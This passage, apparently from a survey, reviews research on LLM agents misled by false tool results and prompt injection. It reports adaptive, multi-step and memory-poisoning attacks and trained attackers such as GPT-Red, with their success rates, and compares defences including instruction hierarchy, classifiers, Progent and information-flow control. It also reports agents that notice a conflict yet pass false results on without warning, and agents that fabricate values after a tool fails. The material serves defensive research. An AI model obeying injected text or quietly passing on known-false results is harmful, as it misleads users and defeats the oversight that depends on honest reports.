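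Llama-3 opened a fake paper in only 5.6% of runs, the lowest rate in the table, but in most runs it searched at most once before answering. Zhan and colleagues counted an agent as engaged if it retrieved at least one paper and followed at least one set of references. Llama-3 did both in 8 of its 450 runs and entered the trap in 7 of those.

Counting only engaged runs also raises the entry rates of other models, from 25.3% to 50.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 74.7% to 95.6% for DeepSeek-V3. An agent that ignores its tools avoids their false results but also loses the true ones.

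The adjusted figures also call for caution, because an agent has the most chances to encounter a fake in runs where it follows references. The fairest comparison would have every agent use its tools equally. Zhan and colleagues do not break down the newer models' results by engagement, so part of the difference between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, for example, may come from how much each one explored.

### False results that override correct answers

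It can be reasonable for a model to accept a false search result. If a model's knowledge ends in January and a search names a new chancellor in April, the model should normally believe the search. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore first checked what each model could answer without tools. They tested 14 models, mostly small or mid-sized, on answering factual questions with a web search, summarising documents with a second language model as assistant, and doing arithmetic with a code interpreter.

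| Tool | False result appears in the final answer | Same, when the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Assistant model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These figures are averages over the 14 models for plausible falsehoods, such as a former office-holder in place of the current one. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading altered results. The models even repeated an answer taken from an unrelated question in 12.6% of search runs. For example, one altered page gave the name of the German chancellor as "11".

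Yang and colleagues also tried four stronger models on 90 of the search questions. When the false answer reached them, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 52.0% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 59.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 49.2% and Grok 4.6 in 48.9%. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. With so few questions, the margins of error are too wide to rank the four models. Later models may do better, although size and quality seem to have helped less here than one might expect.

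The search test was harder than Zhan and colleagues' in one respect, because Yang and colleagues rewrote every result relevant to the answer. The agent could check several pages that agreed with one another only against its own memory, and a careful person might also have accepted the false answer. The arithmetic results are harder to excuse. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the problems unaided, but it reported the false output in 49.1% of the cases where it could have solved the problem itself. The models reported outputs with the wrong sign in 14.7% of cases, compared with 56.3% for outputs with the right sign but the wrong size.

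Errors also accumulate when a task needs several tools. Six of the models had to look up a literary fact and then use it in a calculation. They got more than 98% of the answers right with correct tools, but between 20% and 26% right when both tools returned false results.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that search over many steps and then write a long report. They added misleading documents to the search results for 100 research tasks. The systems were DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, as well as Gemini Deep Research. On average, 54.7% of reports endorsed the false conclusion when a misleading document was planted, compared with none when it was not.

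Whether the document came first or last in the search results made almost no difference, but when the systems read it mattered much more. The open systems adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they read the document before starting their research and in 44.2% when they read it midway, and the rate rose sharply when they read it just before the final write-up. Wen and colleagues found the opposite for planted commands, which worked best when they came early. This may be because a command needs later actions to corrupt, while a false fact only has to be believed when the agent writes its answer.

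An agent can perform worse with false tool results than with no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of the same agent on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. One version received the right pages, one received nothing, and one received paragraphs from the wrong pages. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with the right pages, 52.7 with nothing and 2.8 with the wrong pages. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7, respectively.

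An agent does best to ignore a fully corrupted channel, as in the invoice example, but these agents did not ignore it. Qwen2.5-7B's score did recover to 39.1 when only the early results were misleading and later searches returned the right pages. All the models in this study are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a television investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. This was enough for several chatbots to list the tracker among their top recommendations, without any commands hidden in the pages.

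### An attacker that learns

In all these tests, the researchers decided in advance what the false results would look like, so the tests show how agents respond to reasonable forgeries rather than the worst possible ones. *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the worst case by training the attacker. It is the closest language-model equivalent of the adversaries that researchers trained against simulated robots.

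The attacker is a language model, Qwen3-8B, and the victim is a team of agents running on Qwen3-14B that work together on a task. The attacker controls one agent's tools. It sees that agent's calls and the true results, and it may rewrite at most three results per task. It doesn't see the messages between agents or anything inside the models. The attacker keeps a record of attacks that worked, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the team fails.

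| Type of task | No attack | Attacker without reinforcement learning | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 67.4 | 55.2 | 40.9 |
| Research | 58.7 | 51.0 | 40.1 |
| Web | 48.3 | 36.9 | 26.0 |

Each figure averages two benchmarks and three ways of organising the team. Because the benchmarks use different scoring rules, the drop in score is more informative than the score itself. Training roughly doubled the damage in every type of task. The attacker also did more harm when it could alter more results, up to five, the most that Yan and colleagues tried.

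Scores fell somewhat less for teams with a supervising agent, presumably because another agent sometimes catches the error. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, these teams' score fell from 71.9 to 46.5, while the score of teams that passed work along a chain fell from 65.8 to 33.3.

In the theory's terms, this attacker's only objective is to lower the victim's reward. Yan and colleagues limit how often it can lie rather than how large each lie can be, which is a more natural limit for text. As with the robots, a better attacker might lower the scores further. The attacker could also write anything into a result, so false facts may not account for all the damage.

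The victims were not strong models. Yan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.1-70B and Ministral-3-8B as victims. The first two lost about 20 points on coding, and the other two lost about 25. It is unknown whether a trained attacker would do comparable harm to a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.8. Testing this seems to be one of the more useful experiments to run.

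### Noticing the problem and doing something about it

In many cases, agents notice that something is wrong with a false result but pass it on anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote before giving a false arithmetic result as their answer. The larger of two Qwen3 reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of cases and wrote the correct number in 64.2%, but only 12 of its 173 final answers warned the user. The smaller one mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of cases and never warned the user.

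These figures may overstate how much the models understood, since the count of conflicts includes remarks about formatting or rounding. Reasoning summaries from GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% of cases, but a summary can leave out parts of the reasoning. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search or arithmetic result included a warning, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

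Models seem to be less critical of false results from a tool than of the same results from a user. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, six models repeated 40.2% of false arithmetic results when a tool returned them and 1.8% when the user supplied them as information. The prompt told the agents to use the code tool, so some of the difference may come from following that instruction rather than from trusting the tool.

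Zhu and colleagues' study contains a similar contrast. They kept a misleading document only if all five models that checked it with a search engine judged it misleading. Three of the five were the models that ran the open research systems. These models could recognize the documents as misleading when checking was their only task, but relied on them when they had a report to write.

#### Broken tools

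Agents are more honest about a tool failure when the tool's response discloses it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents reported failures stated in the response. When the response gave no sign of failure, they made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with deliberately faulty tools, over 2,100 runs. Between 6% and 26% of runs, depending on the agent, ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was highest, up to 38%, when tools returned only part of the data. When a tool refused outright, the agent usually admitted that it had failed. Neither study involved an attacker, but an attacker can choose which kind of failure the agent sees, and would naturally choose one that looks like success.

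*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a disaster-relief task whose instructions required a check with a particular tool, which the researchers had removed. The newest models handled this visible gap well. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 told the user that the tool was missing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to go on. In another case, Gemini 3 Flash treated a tool's approval as proof of something that the tool did not check. These individual cases don't show how often each behaviour occurs.

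#### Telling the agent to be careful

When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the share of false results in their answers fell from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. The instruction is worth including because it adds only one sentence to the prompt, but most of the problem remains.

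Bi and colleagues followed ten shopping agents from when they first saw a fake brand to their final recommendation. A prompt urging caution made the agents look for independent evidence more often, but it rarely led an agent that had already adopted the fake brand to drop it. The agents were also worse at recognising false evidence when several kinds, such as ratings, certificates and user reviews, seemed to confirm one another.

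*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) helps explain why checking so often fails. Agents answered questions about small tables of data, such as which store had the highest revenue. A proxy altered what the data tool returned, for example by attaching the right amount to the wrong store, but left the table itself intact, so an agent could always find the correct answer by looking again. On 34 numerical tasks in one common agent framework, the success rate fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini, 38% for Qwen3.6-35B, and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

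Tao and Yin then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt at 118 tasks. The proxy altered only the first suitable result, so the agent could see clean data on its second attempt. The agent succeeded in 89% of tasks with one attempt, in all of them when it started over from scratch, and in 90% when it received its first answer with an instruction to verify it.

This looks like evidence that a first answer biases the check, but errors in the automatic scoring may explain it instead. People also scored 20 tasks, and they gave the verifying agent 100% where the software had given it 80%. The safer reading is that telling the agent to verify was no better than letting it try again.

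Whether misled agents recovered depended on the data they received when they looked again. In a smaller experiment on public tables, Tao and Yin misled agents and then varied what they saw next. With clean data, agents that started again were right 48 times out of 48, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 times. When the proxy had altered every relevant entry, both were right 0 times out of 48. In longer tests where the proxy could alter any result, Tao and Yin counted 101 runs in which an agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those runs, the agent had done roughly what a careful agent should do, but every relevant check had also returned data altered by the same proxy.

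## How well do training and filtering protect an agent?

Developers have put less effort into stopping false results than into stopping planted commands. Many of their defences keep the agent's structure, in which one model reads every tool output and chooses every action. The developer retrains that model, marks up its input, or adds a second model to screen the first model's input or output.

### What each defence looks at

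*Instruction-hierarchy training* teaches the model to rank instructions by source. As *GPT-Red* describes it, the agent software labels each piece of text with its origin. System messages rank highest, followed in order by developer messages, user messages and tool outputs. When two instructions conflict, training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. The defence works only if the model gives more weight to the label than to anything in the text that suggests a different origin. Training makes this more likely, but nothing in the network enforces it.

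StruQ and SecAlign reduce the ranking to two fields, one for the user's instruction and one for the tool output. The software separates the fields with reserved markers and deletes any such markers from the data so that an outsider can't forge a boundary. StruQ's training examples include commands in the data field, which the correct answer ignores. SecAlign trains on pairs of answers to the same attacked input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted command, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Both methods rely on which field a sentence is in. In the theory's terms, they try to make δ small for one kind of change, the addition of a command to the data.

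Spotlighting requires no training. The software separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, and the prompt includes instructions for how the model should treat each. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both methods depend on the model following the added instructions.

A classifier reads the tool output before the agent does and blocks it if it looks like an injection. Most classifiers are small language models that developers have trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks, so they rely on similarity to past attacks. A developer can also ask a large model for a yes-or-no verdict, or block text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which catches strings of gibberish. Data Sentinel instead tests how the text affects a model by asking the model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text. If the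 model fails, Data Sentinel treats the text as an injection.

Some defences check each action the agent proposes before it is carried out. Task Shield checks at each step whether the action serves the user's instruction. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool outputs and not from the user.

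*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for attacks that unfold over many steps. A small model keeps a running summary of anything relevant to security and uses it to approve or block each action. In a long task, this takes far less computation than rereading the full history before every action. The checker cut the success rate of an attack that spreads its injections over several steps to 0%, and the agent still completed 73% of its ordinary tasks, about as many as without the checker. However, the attacker in this test did not know about the defence.

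### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

Researchers have usually tested defences on lists of published attacks. In a survey, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated search to write the injected text, while tests of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

In the theory of manipulated observations, a model and its defence together form one fixed policy π, whether the developer has retrained the model or added a filter. The worst case for that policy is a minimum over B(s), which here contains every text the attacker could write in the fields it controls. A benchmark tries only a handful of those texts, so the damage it finds can't be greater than the true worst case and may be far smaller. Published attacks are an especially poor sample because the people who built the defence had seen them and had often used them in training.

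*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 87 long tasks with six ways of wording the injection. GPT-5 carried out the planted task 1.2% of the time with the oldest wording, which earlier benchmarks also use, and between 33% and 59% of the time with the other five. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 3.5% of the time with the oldest wording and between 23% and 63% with the others. A benchmark limited to the oldest wording would have made both models look nearly immune.

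An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against a particular defence. Typically, a program generates texts, measures how close each one brings the agent to the attacker's goal, keeps the best and uses them to generate more. Once the defence is fixed, choosing the most harmful observation is a decision problem for the adversary, as in the SA-MDP, and this search solves it approximately. As with the attacks on simulated robots, a failed search doesn't prove that the defence is secure.

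### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on two agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama-3-8B. The defences included three detectors, paraphrasing of the outside text, several kinds of prompt and adversarial fine-tuning. Half of the 100 test cases were attempts to cause direct harm, and half were attempts to steal data. The attacker had full access to the agent and its defence. It used gradients, which measure how changes to an input would change the output, to find a string that made the agent more likely to make the attacker's tool call. Against a detector, the string also had to make the text look harmless.

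The attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defence. One trained detector caught 61% of the original commands, but only 1% of the optimised ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. Even with a defence, the Llama agent obeyed optimised commands far more often than it had obeyed the original ones without any defence (9%).

These models were small and are now old, and few attackers have access to the internals of the agent they target. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that optimisation-based attacks of this kind work less well on larger and newer models.

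In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences, some of which protect against users seeking forbidden content rather than against injection. They did not depend on gradients, and for each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to work, usually an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning or a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising texts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

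| Defence | Type | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers and prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on separate fields | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained with a later version of SecAlign. StruQ failed in every case tested, although in that test the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. Because the tests followed each defence's original set-up, the scores do not show which is best.

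On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in each scenario at least one human participant succeeded. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people made more varied attempts than one program, but it shows that the search had not found the worst case. In the attacks on classifiers, the search also received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which real attackers may not have.

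Many of the texts that got past the classifiers presented the harmful step as a requirement of company policy or a prerequisite for the user's own task, rather than openly trying to override the user. A classifier can't block such text without also blocking many genuine notices. In the terms of *Beyond Instruction Override*, the search had moved from attacking the agent's objective to attacking its beliefs about the rules. Instruction injection therefore starts to resemble a false-data attack when it has to get past a defence.

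A less thorough search can also do substantial damage. *AutoDojo* (2026) optimises injections with few queries and without training the attacker. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the optimised ones succeeded. Attacks also worked considerably better when the user's request was vague, presumably because the agent had less reason to find an extra step suspicious.

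### Attacks spread over many steps

A real agent may read dozens of tool outputs in one task, and an attacker who controls several of them can spread a command across them. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with several attacking models. One plans a series of plausible steps that connect the user's task to the harmful one, another writes the text for each tool output and revises it based on what the agent does, and a third judges whether the attack has succeeded.

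They also tried two slower attacks. One gradually shifts the agent's objective, for instance by filling product descriptions with reasons to prefer a certain brand when the user has asked for the cheapest item. The other plants false records of the user's preferences in the agent's long-term memory, where they can affect a later task.

| Model | Single planted command | Command spread over several steps | Gradual change of objective | False memories |
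|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% |

GPT-5.1 looked safe when the attacker used a single standard command, but it was ten times as likely to obey a command spread over several steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both, but false memories misled it in more than a third of cases. This may be because a remembered preference seems to come from the user, so training a model to rank instructions by source doesn't teach it to distrust that preference. Both models have since been replaced.

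A classifier on tool outputs reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.1 from 21.5% to 2.8% for the spread-out command and from 73.7% to 7.8% for the change of objective, but only from 51.3% to 38.5% for false memories. The attacks do not seem to have been optimised against the classifier, so the two large improvements might not hold against an adaptive attack. Repeating the user's request at every step barely affected the spread-out command, which still succeeded 20.8% of the time.

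### Training against an attacker that learns

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures of StruQ and Meta SecAlign to the fact that both were trained on attacks chosen in advance. Image recognition researchers had run into the same problem. Their networks became meaningfully robust only when they kept searching for new attacks that worked on the network as it changed during training, and then only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

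OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for new attacks on the company's browser agent so that developers can fix the weaknesses early. GPT-Red, an attacking model OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Its training took about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs.

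*GPT-Red* calls the method self-play. In each round, the training software selects a task, a defending model, a place to insert text and a harmful goal. The attacker drafts the text, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. The software then inserts the final version, unless the attacker has changed something that a real outsider could not. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one if it both resists the attack and completes its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work.

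A smaller experiment compared a learning attacker with two that did not learn, one of which could test and revise its drafts. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. A learning attacker that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow class of tricks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-Red produced a large and varied collection of attacks, but it did not keep learning as GPT-5.6 improved.

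In experiments with simulated robots, training on attacked observations made the humanoid perform far worse even without an attack, and alternating training was unreliable on its own. But OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability in GPT-5.6.

The difference is probably partly because the language model was already good at its tasks before this training began. The kind of attack may matter more, because a robot needs the readings that the adversary alters, while an agent loses nothing by ignoring a planted command. If this explanation is right, planted commands are the easy case for self-play, and similar training against false figures could run into the same problem as the robots' training.

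Mou and colleagues tried adversarial training on a scale that a university could afford. They generated 60 simulated environments with places where an outsider could write text, and trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. After supervised training on successful runs without attacks, the models went through reinforcement learning with this reward for a run τ:

R(τ) = R_task(τ) − R_injected(τ)

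R_task measures how much of the user's task the agent completed, and R_injected measures how much of the attacker's task it completed. An agent gets a reward of 1 if it completes only the user's task, and 0 if it completes both tasks or does nothing, so the reward does not favour refusal over useful work.

On AgentDojo, which Mou and colleagues had not used for training, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 18.3% of the time after this training, down from 29.2%. The share of user tasks it completed under attack rose from 43.1% to 52.1%. Attacks still succeeded 27.1% of the time against a comparison model that had supervised training and reinforcement learning, apparently without the planted attacks, so the planted attacks seem to account for most of the drop. On Mou and colleagues' own benchmark, though, the comparison model did almost as well, with attacks succeeding 19.3% of the time against it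 and 18.1% against the model trained on attacks. Their attacker used six fixed strategies and did not learn, so the experiment does not show how the trained models would fare against an attacker with new strategies.

### The laboratories' latest results

OpenAI reports rapid improvement in its models' resistance to these attacks. *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human participants. Against GPT-5.6, the attacker's average success rate per attempt in those scenarios was below 4%. When OpenAI reran the human participants' attacks on GPT-5.6, none succeeded. One family of attacks, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time and now works less than 10% of the time.

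The best-known figure, GPT-5.6's 0.05% failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections, covers commands in chat messages, not in tool outputs. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that the system card, the safety report published with the model, gives higher attack success rates for tools and outside content. GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept out of training, some of which consisted of GPT-Red's strongest attacks. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra calls that model significantly more robust than GPT-5.6.

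Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report similar progress on older tests. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail on less than 1% of the attacks carried over from the Gray Swan arena, the same public competition. The researchers then built a stronger attack, in which sixteen copies of a language model, in teams of two, look for a text that makes the agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The copies share notes and can see one another's best attempts. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a set of health readings.

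The agents had 320 attempts per scenario and 100 scenarios. Each figure below is the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

| Defending model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
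| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

These results can be read as evidence that training works. Each generation of models from OpenAI and Google has done better than the last, including on attacks that the developers kept out of training. The weaker attacker failed in all 150 attempts against Gemini 4 Argon. The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table perform well on ordinary benchmarks, but attacks on them almost always succeed, so general ability alone does not make a model resistant.

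The results can also be read as showing that an attacker who keeps trying still gets through. Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 34% after 320. This can happen even when few individual attempts succeed. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. In practice, successful attacks probably cluster in certain scenarios, which would lower that figure, while an attacker who learned from failed attempts would raise it.

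Better models also make better attackers. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attack fell from 73% to 34%. It fell to 5% when the stronger attacker started with no stored strategies but could save the ones that worked. They did not report this last test with Gemini 4 Argon as the defender, so its 66% may not be close to the worst case. One skill that set the stronger attacker apart was making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task, which again relies on a false belief about the task.

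This test favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacking agents practised on the exact task they would attack, whereas someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask. Because the unwanted actions were harmless, the defending model could not use its knowledge of what is dangerous. Google's additional defences outside the model were also switched off. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with those defences on, a version of the attack broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six scenarios, using at most 25 attempts on each, compared with two scenarios for an existing open-source attack.

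The results suggest that training protects an agent against most casual attackers but not against determined ones. Training has made successful injections much harder to find, and since most injections on the web are crude copies of a few templates, training probably stops nearly all of them. But an attacker can practise in private on any publicly available model and publish only the text that works. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should add defences outside the model rather than rely on training alone.

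## Does isolating untrusted text also stop false data?

Kurakin and colleagues recommend adding defences outside the model. These limit what untrusted text can reach or cause, even when the text fools the model. They work through the structure of the software, so they can stop an attack without recognising it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their three latest emails and send the summary to their colleague Bob on Slack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses a very similar task. One of the emails comes from an attacker, who could include a command to forward the whole inbox to a stranger or a false claim that Friday's project deadline has moved to the following Wednesday.

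### Planning before reading

In a *plan-then-execute* design, the agent chooses its tools before it reads anything an outsider could have written. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a strict version in which a trusted planner reads the user's request and fixes the tool calls and outputs the task requires. A monitor then allows or blocks every call, including requests to read more content.

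For the email task, the plan is to read three emails and send one message to Bob. If the model follows the attacker's command to forward the inbox, the monitor blocks the call because it isn't in the plan. This guarantees that the agent makes no call outside the plan, but it doesn't cover the content of the message, so Bob may still read that the deadline is Wednesday.

Such a plan works only if the right sequence of calls doesn't depend on what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if a single sequence of calls and a single final response would solve it whatever the data. The email task is data-independent because a plan can refer to "the summary" by name, whatever it contains.

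They sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated offices and banks, in this way. Their percentages imply that 26 tasks need no model to read untrusted text, and that another 51 need a model to read it but still allow a fixed plan. In the remaining 20, the agent has to see some data before it can choose its next tool call. A request to add a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one would belong to this group.

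### A second model to do the reading

The *dual-LLM* pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the pattern's purpose as keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

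In the email task, the software fetches the three emails and stores them in a variable. The planning model receives the variable's name but not its contents. It has the quarantined model summarise the contents, and the software stores the summary in a second variable. The planning model then outputs an instruction to send Bob a message containing the second variable, and the software replaces the variable's name with the summary when it makes the call.

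The command to forward the inbox therefore reaches only a model that cannot forward anything. The false deadline also reaches this model, which puts it in the summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still manipulate the model's answers, for example with an email that makes it return an empty summary.

For the calendar task, the planning model needs to know whether any email proposes a meeting. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no" and show the planning model only that answer. An attacker can hardly fit a command into a yes or no, so a developer may reasonably let the answer influence the next step.

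A false fact fits in much less space than a command. The invoice agent from the earlier example needs to know only whether an invoice is genuine. If an attacker controls that one answer, the company loses as much as if the agent had read the whole forged record.

### Permissions for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks its tool calls against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool, depending on their arguments. For the email task, a language model would read the user's request and write rules that allow the agent to read three emails and send Slack messages to Bob with any text. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so it would stop the agent from forwarding the inbox. The agent would receive an error message and could continue with the summary.

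Sometimes the request doesn't reveal which tools the task will need. In Shi and colleagues' own example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. After the agent reads the list, the language model proposes new rules. A solver, which is a program for deciding whether logical conditions can hold together, then compares the new policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies the new policy automatically only when

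A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy that would add any call to the permitted set needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee *monotonic confinement*.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers approved every policy expansion automatically. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person could review them with little effort. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

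Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, and attacks that affect only the agent's text. Both exclusions cover the false deadline. The update rule also seems to let false data misdirect the agent's permissions. In the to-do example, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and Progent narrows the agent's permission from messaging anyone to messaging only that name. If the lookup returned the attacker's name instead, Progent would narrow the permission to the attacker. The solver would accept this without approval, because the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one.

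### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to each piece of data and carries them along as the agent uses the data. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from both kinds is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text based on both. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy.

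This is very restrictive for an ordinary agent. Once it reads one untrusted email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every call it requests afterwards. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted fields in variables and leaving trusted ones visible. A developer can then require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient be trusted, while allowing the message's text to be untrusted.

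Under that policy, the email agent can send its summary, but the summary includes the false deadline. The developer could also require the text to be trusted, but then the agent could not send summaries of outsiders' emails.

The formal guarantee covers *explicit flows*, in which data passes directly into a tool call, but not *implicit flows*, in which data affects only which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues thought a guarantee that covered both would be too restrictive for practical use.

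CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines several of these ideas. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a planning model that turns the user's request into a Python program, which fixes the order of the tool calls, and a quarantined model that processes the untrusted data. Another layer tracks which data each value depends on and checks the security policies whenever the program calls a tool. For the email task, the program would fetch the emails, pass them to the quarantined model and send its answer to Bob.

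Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that the original CaMeL system completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, but their citation for this figure leads to a different paper. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL as much more secure on that benchmark than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or filtering the list of tools, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

In Costa and colleagues' count, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against FIDES, while 152 succeeded against a basic agent. They left out some cases that the benchmark had scored as successes, including attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions. The false deadline would be one of these, so the perfect score is little evidence of whether FIDES stops false data. With GPT-4o, the basic agent completed 70% to 99% of ordinary tasks in the four settings, and FIDES completed 41% to 59%. The gap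 was smaller with o1, a stronger model at the time.

### What a fixed plan does to the bound

Under the theory of manipulated observations, the damage from an attack is at most α·δ, where δ is the largest change a false observation can cause in the agent's behaviour. The following application of the theory to planned agents is an inference, not a published result.

Each action is a pair (f, x), where f is the tool and x its arguments. If the planner fixes f before the agent reads anything, a false observation can't change it, so the total variation distance between the distributions of tools under the true and false observations is 0. But the damage depends on the whole pair, and once f is fixed, the distance between the two distributions of pairs equals the distance between the two distributions of x. An agent that nearly always writes "Friday" after the true email and "Wednesday" after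 the false one has a δ close to 1, so its bound is as loose as it would be without a plan.

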